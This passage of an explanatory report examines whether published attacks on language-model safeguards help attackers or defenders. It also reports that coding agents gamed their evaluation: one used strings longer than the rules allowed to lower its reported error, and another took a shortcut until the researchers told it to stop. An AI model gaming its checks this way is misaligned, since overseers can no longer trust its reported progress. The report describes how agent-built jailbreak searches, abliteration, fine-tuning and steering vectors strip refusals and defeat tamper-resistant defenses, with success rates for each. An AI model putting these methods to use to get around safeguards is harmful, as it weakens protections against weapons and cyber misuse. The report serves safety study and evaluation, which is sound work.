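One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that screens messages for other models. The researchers tested the attacks on 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 48 percent of them past the filter. Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms in two runs, and one from the second run got 80 percent past it. For the best algorithm from the first run, *Claudini* gives 75 percent in one place and 40 percent in another, so it is unclear whether the improvement can be repeated.

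The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 hardened against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's AI system will read. The best published method succeeded 82 percent of the time after Optuna had tuned its settings, and the best agent-written algorithms succeeded every time. The agents had developed these algorithms on three smaller, unrelated models. An attacker can rerun an algorithm on each new target whose weights are available, whereas a GCG string has to work on a model it was not made for.

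These results matter even though an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A company may use an open-weight filter to guard its chatbot, and the attacker can't change the company's copy. But the attacker can download the same filter, search for as long as necessary for strings that get past it, and use them on the company's system. Because the filter is the same, the strings don't have to transfer from one model to another. The attacker still has to get the chatbot behind the filter to answer.

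The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, and each run used five data-center GPUs. Companies that sell closed models couldn't prevent this work by making their agents refuse it, because Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and independently combined the same two published methods.

### Was public code necessary?

*Claudini* directly tests how much the agents depended on earlier publications. In some runs the agents received all 33 attacks, and in others only GCG. The table shows the lowest error each agent reached on a training task in which the search had to make a small model produce a random sequence.

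| Agent | All 33 attacks | GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

The library clearly helped. Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. But Claude Opus 4.6 started from GCG alone and still beat the strongest published method, which had an error of 3.78 with its original settings.

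In the GCG-only runs, the agents had GCG's code and access to the internet, where Claude found another published attack and used it. These runs therefore don't show what an agent could do without any published research. The experiment supports the claim that the public library made the agents much better, but it doesn't show whether an agent would have invented something like GCG by itself.

It also suggests that withholding code now achieves less than it did in 2024, when FailSpy and Labonne built on the refusal-direction team's notebook. If an agent can find a paper and write a working program from its description, then publishing the description provides most of what publishing the code would. With an agent's help, people also need less skill to use such papers.

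People still had to supervise the work. In the first run against the filter, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. The reported error fell, but the attacks did no better on new requests. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that solved the training task without improving the algorithm, and the researchers had to tell it to stop.

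The team released all the algorithms and the evaluation code. They argue that the risk of serious misuse is limited because the attacks require access to the target model's weights and are not a dramatic advance on existing jailbreaks. They add that the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them. This argument assumes attackers would find the flaws anyway, but the team's own comparison suggests they would find them more slowly without the published library.

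### What attackers use

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, released five months before GCG, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) asked whether criminals used this kind of research. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients or the kind of inputs researchers design to fool a model.

The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that had been known for decades.

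Similar evidence comes from a 2021 competition in which contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The teams in first and third place, with 320 and 608 attempts, relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Yet of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of human work.

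A later paper, *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), counts the same phishing pages as evidence that criminals are turning to techniques for evading AI detectors, though it agrees that the criminals rely on their knowledge of phishing. The two papers differ mostly on what to call an attack on machine learning. Neither gives an example of a criminal running published research code.

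None of this evidence is about chatbots, and the search ended before GCG existed, so it can't show whether anyone has used GCG since. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their work, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

However, the more recent attacks on computer systems fit their explanation. ARTEX's users could describe the job as penetration testing, and other criminals run uncensored models. Someone who can get help with a one-sentence pretext, or from a model that never refuses, has no reason to run a search algorithm. Zou and colleagues also regarded manual jailbreaking as the main way people attacked chatbots.

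If criminals did use GCG strings on a closed model, its developer would be in the best position to notice, because the strings look so unlike normal messages. Outsiders would mostly depend on the developer to report it. The argument from cost has also weakened since 2023. Computing gradients used to require a specialist, but a coding agent can now do the programming for the price of a subscription. The cheapest way to jailbreak one of the best-defended models may have changed since then.

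### What defenders gained

Defenders started using GCG quickly. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, published two months after GCG, tested safeguards against it using the default settings from the public code. Several teams proposed filters that detect unnatural text, because GCG's strings are odd. Others found that many of the strings stop working if a few characters change, so a defense can alter each message slightly before passing it to the model. Neither defense helps much against PAIR or *AutoRISE*, whose prompts are ordinary sentences.

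GCG also revealed weaknesses that ordinary safety tests had missed. Meade and colleagues tested a version of Llama-2 whose only safety training was a few hundred examples of refusals. Without an attack, it gave harmful answers to 2.1 percent of the requests in five benchmarks, compared with 1.0 percent for Starling 7B, which had more thorough training based on preferences. Judged by these figures alone, both models would have seemed fairly safe. Under attack, however, the models trained only on examples were jailbroken faster and more often than those trained on preferences, a finding that can help developers decide how to train their next model.

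A natural next step is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right response. The paper introducing the benchmark HarmBench applies this to language models. Zou and colleagues were cautious about it because, in image recognition, the same approach is slow, makes models less accurate, and is used by few companies.

The results for Meta-SecAlign show how much a test's outcome depends on the attack. The 70-billion-parameter model had a reputation for resisting prompt injection, but tuned versions of published attacks already succeeded 82 percent of the time. A developer who tested GPT-OSS-Safeguard only against published attacks with their usual settings would have concluded that the filter stops about half of them. The *Claudini* team therefore wants every new defense tested against attacks that an agent has developed specifically for it. Such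 tests would measure defenses more accurately but wouldn't strengthen them, and Gautam and colleagues write that no defense has yet proved robust against an attacker who adapts to it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak led to the temporary shutdown of a leading closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department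 had sent the letter ordering the suspension. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, so it needed no optimizer or gradients.

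The company disputed that this was dangerous. In its own tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws without a jailbreak, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no extra help. However, the company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted its product back, and the government gave no details of its concern in the order.

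Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a license (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back online the next day. Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

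After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends first on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with the tools they already have, which is close to the definition of uplift used here. If it adds nothing, the rating is zero. Otherwise the rating also depends on how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily attackers can get it. On that last measure, a public technique receives the highest score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential receives zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its rating, but only if it lets attackers do something they couldn't already do.

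The shutdown did harm, because it also took Fable 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws. But Fable 5 could be shut down and repaired. If it had been an open-weight model, neither the shutdown nor the repair would have reached foreign users who had already downloaded it.

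## Safety benchmarks and the Safety Gap Toolkit

Heretic's search and the agents that improved GCG both depend on scoring thousands of answers automatically. Safety researchers had already built much of what this requires so they could test safeguards.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 tasks that most people would not want a public chatbot to perform, from harassment to help with chemical weapons. Of these, 400 use only text and 110 include an image. The package also contains 18 attack methods and an automatic judge, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to detect whether an answer attempts the harmful task.

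### What a harness saves an attacker

Someone trying to remove a model's safeguards needs harmful requests to test each edit on, a way to tell refusals from answers, and ordinary tasks to check that the model still works. An evaluation harness can supply all of these.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker tries 200 candidate edits and tests each on 100 requests. If a person needs 15 seconds to judge an answer, then

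200 × 100 = 20,000 answers

20,000 × 15 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

An automatic judge does this with almost no human labor. The attacker can then read the 100 answers from the winning edit in 25 minutes.

The 83 hours overstate the uplift from a published judge, though, because an attacker without one wouldn't read every answer. The best existing alternative is to search the answers for stock refusal phrases, as Heretic does. A programmer can write that search in minutes, so a good judge mostly adds accuracy. Writing 100 harmful requests takes perhaps an afternoon.

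Young's 2026 study cites measurements of that accuracy in terms of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person each label half of all answers as refusals, they will agree on about 50 percent by chance. If they agree on 90 percent, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Compared with human labels, phrase matching scored a κ of 0.37, a classifier called WildGuard 0.61, and language models fine-tuned as judges about 0.81.

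The difference between phrase matching and a model judge may matter most after someone has edited the model. On six unmodified models, phrase matching came within 5.5 percentage points of a GPT-4 judge. But a Heretic contributor reported a test in which phrase matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model found more than 33. An attacker who trusted the phrase count could pick an edit that only changed how the model worded its refusals. Young's edited models showed no such gap on average, so this may not happen often.

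The check on ordinary tasks shows whether tampering has damaged a model's general ability. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with settings chosen only to maximize harmful answers, and its score on a test of academic knowledge fell from 59 to 18 percent. The resulting model would agree to almost anything but be of little use. However, attackers don't need safety research to run this check, since every developer uses general tests of ability and many are free.

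An attacker can't learn from any of these scores whether a dangerous answer is correct. HarmBench's judge counts faulty malware as a success, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure safeguards separately from skill. A high score also doesn't mean that the answers were hard to get elsewhere. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several collections. The search turned up answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, the benchmark published with GCG, but to none of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which refer to a specific document or situation. So if a stripped model answers every request in AdvBench, its user could have found about half of the answers with a web search.

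### From AdvBench to abliteration

AdvBench is also the source of a popular set of requests for removing refusals. In 2024 Labonne repackaged its harmful requests as a data set for the abliteration tutorial, according to prog.world's machine translation of the tutorial. Lermen and colleagues had used AdvBench in 2023 to check their fine-tuned copies of Llama 2, and wrote in a forum post, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, that it did not cover the full range of misuse.

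Labonne's set has since become something of a standard. Young ran Heretic with it, using 400 requests to work out the edits and another 100 to score them. Researchers testing defenses against abliteration have used it too. So requests that Zou and colleagues wrote to measure whether attacks succeed are now also used to carry out an attack. Having them ready-made probably saved the first users an afternoon of writing. Later users didn't have to think about data at all, which helps a newcomer following a tutorial more than it helps an expert.

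The reuse has made some safety measurements less reliable. Young set aside 972 harmful requests from several benchmarks for the final test and found that 44 of them matched a request in Labonne's set exactly or nearly. Of the 100 requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, 17 matched. An edit tuned on those requests has in effect been tuned on part of the test, so Young reported results with and without the matching requests.

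The choice of requests can reverse a conclusion. After its refusal directions were removed, the newer Gemma model kept more refusals than the older one, but only because of requests for malicious code, which Young had compiled separately. On the public benchmarks, the newer model kept fewer refusals than the older one.

Some people who measure refusals want to remove them for lawful purposes. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of military questions because ordinary models refuse many legitimate questions about violence, terrorism and weapons technology. For a soldier who needs the information quickly, each refusal is an error. Safety teams can use the same kind of test to check that a safeguard works, while these developers use it to see whether they still have refusals to remove.

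### What HarmBench gave defenders

Before HarmBench, researchers could hardly compare defenses. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers. Changing only how much text the model generated could shift the attack success rate by up to 30 percent.

HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models under the same conditions. No attack worked on every model, and no model resisted every attack. Within a model family, larger models were no harder to jailbreak than smaller ones, but families differed widely. This suggests that developers can improve robustness more by changing how they train a model than by making it bigger.

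The team also used GCG to build a safeguard. GCG took about 20 minutes to find one attack string, which was too slow to run from scratch at every training step. So they kept a pool of 180 strings, improved a few with GCG at each step, and trained the model to refuse the associated requests. The training took 16 hours on eight data-center GPUs. GCG then succeeded against the model 5.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama 2 7B, which was already one of the most resistant models.

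The protection was weaker against attacks that did not resemble GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. The model also scored slightly lower in conversation than a comparable model (6.0 against 6.5). Still, the safeguard came out seven months after the attack it was trained on, which is good evidence that publishing an attack can help defenders. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for improving attacks and defenses together in this way.

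HarmBench concentrates on attacks through the input, however, so defenders of open-weight models also need to test what happens when someone changes the weights.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In July 2025, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, released free software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. The accompanying paper, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, applies the software to open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

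The software removes refusals either by fine-tuning or by abliteration (called "refusal ablation" in the paper). The fine-tuning set has only 51 harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer, while Volkov used thousands.

To estimate how dangerous a model is, the team combined two measurements. The first is accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions test knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks but are harmless in themselves, so models seldom refuse them. The second is compliance, the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The team generated 1,111 of these with a language model and published them without answers. Then

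effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability after removal − effective dangerous capability before

For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 73 percent of the biology questions correctly and complied with almost none of the dangerous ones, so its effective dangerous capability was 0. After abliteration, it answered 74 percent correctly and complied with 98 percent of the dangerous ones, so its effective dangerous capability, and therefore the gap, was 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73.

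The next table gives the product for biology, calculated from the paper's accuracy and compliance figures.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on 51 examples | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | no result |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | no result |
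| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The paper's main finding, that the gap widens as models get larger, holds overall but not at every step. With abliteration, the gap shrinks from 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.66 for the 70-billion-parameter one, because the larger model answered 18 percent of the dangerous questions before any modification.

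In the Qwen family, much of the growth in the gap with model size comes from differences before safeguards are removed. The two smallest models answered about three quarters of the dangerous biology questions as released, so they had few refusals to remove. A small gap can therefore mean either that a safeguard holds up well or that the model barely had one. The figure after removal is more informative for judging misuse risk. It also rises with model size, though fairly slowly above 7 or 8 billion parameters.

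These figures are rough in other ways. A model that guessed at random among the four choices would get 25 percent right, so if it never refused, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. The calculation also assumes that a model does as well on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which the paper acknowledges may overestimate the danger. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than writing instructions that work in a laboratory.

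Abliteration damaged the models less than fine-tuning did. The team asked each model 100 trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while abliteration hardly changed them. Neither method affected the multiple-choice scores much, so an attacker who looked only at those would have missed the difference.

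Perhaps the most useful finding for ordinary companies is that fine-tuning on safe examples can weaken a model's safeguards. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 such examples, many of which showed the model refusing, its compliance with dangerous biology questions rose from 0 to 74 percent. A company that adapts an open-weight model for customer service could accidentally strip the model's safeguards, and would not notice unless it tested for this afterward.

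The toolkit can remove safeguards from models of up to about 300 billion parameters on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. The team had to write separate code to fine-tune the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, and could not abliterate it well.

### The case for publishing a stripping tool

The Safety Gap Toolkit combines a method for removing safeguards with a set of dangerous questions and automatic scoring, which is close to what Heretic does. A critic could reasonably call it a packaged attack.

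Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that FAR.AI released the toolkit to show how fragile current safeguards are, let developers track the problem as models grow, and encourage work on sturdier ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had evaluated their leading open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A developer that tests a model only with its safeguards in place learns little about what people will be able to do with the weights.

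The toolkit probably helped attackers only a little. Both removal methods were already public, Labonne's tutorial was a year old, and copies of Llama 3 with the safeguards removed had been free to download since the spring of 2024. The toolkit also isn't made for novices. A user who wants to abliterate an unsupported type of model has to write some code first, and the largest models need a machine that few people own.

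The 51 training examples include harmful answers, so they saved an attacker work on fine-tuning. But an attacker had less reason to choose fine-tuning than abliteration, which doesn't need such answers and made most of the models more compliant.

Young's 2025 comparison of abliteration tools defends publication more generally by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Young concludes that refusal training that anyone can remove by following a tutorial is "not a security mechanism but a speed bump".

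The conclusion is fair, but it doesn't show that publishing tools to remove safeguards is harmless. The owner of a cipher can keep its key secret, while the developer of an open-weight model has released everything. Safeguards also slow attackers down, even if developers should never have relied on them, so a tool that removes them does some harm.

Dombrowski and colleagues also compare their toolkit to AutoAttack (2020), a standard set of attacks on image-recognition systems. They believe standardized attacks like it spurred progress on robustness in that field and hope for a similar effect on open-weight safeguards. This could work because inventors of a defense tend to test it too gently, and requiring everyone to use the same strong attack would keep weak defenses from scoring well on easy tests.

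The comparison leaves out that open-weight developers can add a stronger defense only to their next release. Companies also don't always use the defenses that improve benchmark results in their products. Zou and colleagues noted that few companies train their image classifiers against attacks.

FAR.AI's work has helped other defenders. *TamperBench*, some of whose authors also work at FAR.AI, includes the toolkit's evaluation among its safety tests and extends the approach to many more attacks and defenses.

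### Tamper-resistant safeguards under attack

The best evidence on whether public attacks lead to better safeguards comes from attempts to make refusals survive changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, TAR. During training, the developer's software repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model on harmful data. It then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still prefer to refuse. In outline, training minimizes

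harmfulness after a simulated attack + λ × damage to ordinary abilities

where λ sets how much weight the ordinary abilities get. The paper describes TAR as the first method to hold up under its own thorough testing.

SEAM, a 2025 method, tries to make a model lose its general abilities if an attacker fine-tunes it to give harmful answers. Fine-tuning makes many small changes to a model's weights. SEAM arranges the weights so that changes that make the model better at harmful answers also make it worse at everything else, which should leave the attacker with a model that complies but is useless.

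Other teams found these defenses much weaker than their inventors reported. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* cites a study from late 2024 in which small changes to the fine-tuning settings defeated TAR and a similar defense. Hossain and colleagues repeat an observation by Casper and colleagues that papers introducing defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

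*TamperBench* tests this systematically. Hossain and colleagues tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings using the optimizer Optuna, which Heretic also uses. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on the academic test. The scorer rates each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

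Every model's average rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, the largest improvement among the hardened versions, but it also greatly reduced the model's score on the academic test. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

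The team itself then applied seven defenses to three models. Most made almost no difference. Two badly damaged the Llama models, lowering their scores on the academic test from around 40 percent to below 10 percent, and the attacks still worked. In smaller trials, a 32-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model without added defenses were about as easy to attack as the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families.

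The optimizer did help the defenders in one experiment. Hossain and colleagues used it to tune a defense called Booster against a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. This might protect a company whose training data accidentally includes a little harmful material. But it made little difference against a full-strength attack, and defenders can't limit a deliberate attacker to 64 steps.

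All of these attacks use training or optimization. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) asked in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* whether an attacker needs either. TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning but don't remove the dangerous knowledge a model already has, so an attacker may only have to stop the model from refusing.

The team tried abliteration and an even simpler method, which starts the model's answer with a few agreeable words. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the simpler method raised the attack success rate by at most 10 percentage points, while abliteration raised it far more. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, before and after abliteration.

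| Benchmark | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR seems to have done better, but its figures are inconsistent, so its resistance to abliteration could be considerable or slight. In a breakdown of the same attack by number of attempts, the paper gives 68 percent for AdvBench and 77 percent for HarmBench, while a separate experiment with the same base model gave 83 percent for BeaverTails. The hardened model also scored only 47 percent on a test of academic knowledge, compared with 68 percent for the original, which agrees with what Hossain and colleagues found.

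The high success rates for abliteration overstate how well an attacker would do with a single edited model. Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used other requests to pick the best single edit against SEAM, it succeeded on 84 percent of AdvBench and 58 percent of BeaverTails but only 8 percent of HarmBench. With five edits, the figures rose to 95, 69 and 90 percent. An attacker with an automatic judge to pick out the answers could use five edited copies without much difficulty.

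Kuo and colleagues used the attack to build a partial defense. Their method simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning, and penalizes the model if the edited copy gives harmful answers. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, it lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 percent but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success rate of abliteration to 67 percent and that of fine-tuning from 77 to 43 percent. On a small Gemma model, it roughly halved the success rate of abliteration, but the model then refused 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none.

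So far, public attacks have done more to expose weak safeguards for open-weight models than to produce strong ones. This is still useful, because a developer who believed the claims made for TAR in 2024 might have released a more dangerous model, and the later tests are a good reason not to. Attackers learned little they could use from these tests, because hardly any popular model had these defenses and ordinary abliteration already worked on models without them.

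Kuo and colleagues think a robust defense will have to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. *TamperBench* can test models built this way, but Hossain and colleagues did not test any.

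## Steering vectors that work in both directions

Fine-tuning and abliteration produce a changed copy of a model, whereas steering acts only while the model runs. Researchers use steering, for example, to make models less likely to refuse harmless questions, but the same method can make a model answer harmful ones.

### Adding and subtracting a vector

Steering replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + a·v

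where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength of the push. A negative a pushes the opposite way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has two numbers per activation and that v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, points toward refusal. The dot product h · v measures how far an activation extends in that direction. Because v · v = 1,

h′ · v = h · v + a

so steering raises or lowers this score by exactly a. If the model refuses whenever the score is above 5, the results are:

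| Request | Activation | No steering | a = 3 | a = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4, refuses | 9.4, refuses | 3.4, answers |
| Harmful but disguised | (3, 3.5) | 4.6, answers | 7.6, refuses | 1.6, answers |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 2.2, answers | 5.2, refuses | −0.8, answers |

A developer could use v to make the model refuse the disguised request, but the model would then refuse the harmless one too. Anyone who has v and can steer the model can change the sign of v and get an answer to the openly harmful request. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) cites research showing that real models are often easier to steer in one direction than the other.

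Unlike abliteration, steering lasts only as long as the software keeps adding the vector, so a user can switch it on and off at runtime, as Morise (2026) notes in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Steering also requires access to the model's internals during each answer. Attackers who have the weights therefore gain little from it, since they can abliterate the model once and then run it in any ordinary program. Steering could help attackers more when a company hosts the model and lets customers steer it, because those customers can't edit the weights.

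### Vectors with no harmful purpose

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering weakens refusal even when the vectors aren't chosen to affect it. They used random vectors and vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can label with a topic. They tried 1,000 vectors of each kind on each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Another model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe.

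Random vectors raised the share of harmful requests answered from zero to 17 percent on Llama 3 8B and 10 percent on Qwen 2.5 7B. Features raised it to 11 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. In a matched test on a single request for bomb-making instructions, features did 2 to 4 percentage points better than random vectors. Of the 1,000 features, 668 got answers to at least five requests. The most effective, labeled "brand identity", got answers to 49.

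So steering vectors with no harmful purpose raise compliance. However, the vectors added in the full test were larger in magnitude than a typical activation, so it was more a stress test than a measure of everyday steering.

The team also combined these weak effects into a stronger attack by averaging 20 random vectors that had each got an answer to the bomb request. On the other 99 requests, the averaged vector raised compliance from 5.7 to 63.4 percent on Falcon3 7B and roughly doubled it, to 50.4 percent, on Llama 3 70B, but lowered it on Qwen 2.5 32B. Finding the 20 vectors typically took 100 to 500 attempts and required only the ability to steer the model and read its answers.

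Some services have offered that ability. Korznikov and colleagues applied the brand-identity feature to Llama 3.1 8B through a public interface from the company Goodfire, using the default settings, and the model wrote a scam email asking for a social security number. They had picked the feature because it worked well, so the demonstration isn't evidence of how often an ordinary customer would run into the problem.

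A company can also weaken its own model without letting anyone else steer it. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, computed two vectors from harmless data. One reduced needless refusals, and the other made the model answer in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They then attacked the steered models as outsiders who could only send messages. The vector against needless refusals raised the attack success rate of plain HarmBench requests on Llama 3 8B from 2 to 38.5 percent. On Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised it from 0 to 11.5 percent, although it had nothing to do with refusal. Automated jailbreaks also succeeded more often on Llama 2 7B (figures in percent):

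| Jailbreak method | Requests | No steering | Vector against refusals | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77 | 95 | 88.75 |
| PAIR | 50 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| TAP | 50 | 20 | 34 | 26 |

The test used only 50 requests, so the JSON vector's effect on PAIR and TAP amounts to two or three extra successes. The result for CoP, which combines persuasion techniques, is more reliable.

Both vectors changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of an answer. Refusal training seems to act mainly on those first words. A model that opens with a curly bracket instead of an apology tends to go on to answer.

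In the two-number example, suppose a formatting vector is w = (0.6, −0.8). Its dot product with v is −0.28, so it points slightly away from refusal. Adding w at strength 6 lowers the refusal score by 6 × 0.28 = 1.68. The openly harmful request's score drops from 6.4 to 4.72, and the model answers.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in real models. The researchers steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, toward traits such as flattery and openness, and measured how well simple jailbreaks worked. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In every model but the smallest, the vector's similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in this effect. The trait's name predicted the effect less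 well. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems sounds dangerous, but it made the models harder to jailbreak.

One possible fix is to remove the part of a steering vector that overlaps with the refusal direction before using the vector. When Li and colleagues did this, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11 to 25 percent, depending on the model. So although the overlap helps predict the damage, it accounts for only a small part of it. Refusal may involve other directions too, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or later layers may restore what Li and colleagues removed.

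Ordinary safety tests can miss the damage altogether. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five methods to reduce needless refusals in four models. They included examples of properly refused requests when computing the vectors, so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. The table gives safety scores out of 100, where higher is safer, for the method that subtracts one average from another.

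| Model | Plain harmful requests, before → after steering | With a jailbreak added, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The vectors look nearly safe on requests without a jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé use the model's activations to explain why jailbreaks change this. A harmful request with a jailbreak added produces activations much like those of a harmless one, as the disguised request did in the two-number example, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless questions also encourages it to answer the jailbroken request.

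### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) treat sign reversal as a general problem for AI alignment. They argue that a model must represent bad behavior to avoid it, and that training makes this representation sharper and more distinct from the model's other representations. An adversary can then reverse the model's behavior along that one direction while leaving its other abilities intact. They conclude that better-aligned models may be easier to misalign.

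They illustrate this with a model's attitude to Vladimir Putin. They suppose that in a strongly aligned model, the activations that lead to pro-Putin answers form a separate cluster, and adding one fixed vector to the activations behind neutral answers moves them into it. In a weakly aligned model, they expect the clusters to overlap, and adding the same vector often fails to do this. They give no measurements to support either expectation.

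To test the claim directly, researchers would compute a vector for one model at several stages of safety training and check whether steering at the same relative strength reverses the behavior of later versions more reliably. None of these studies did this, but some of their results are relevant.

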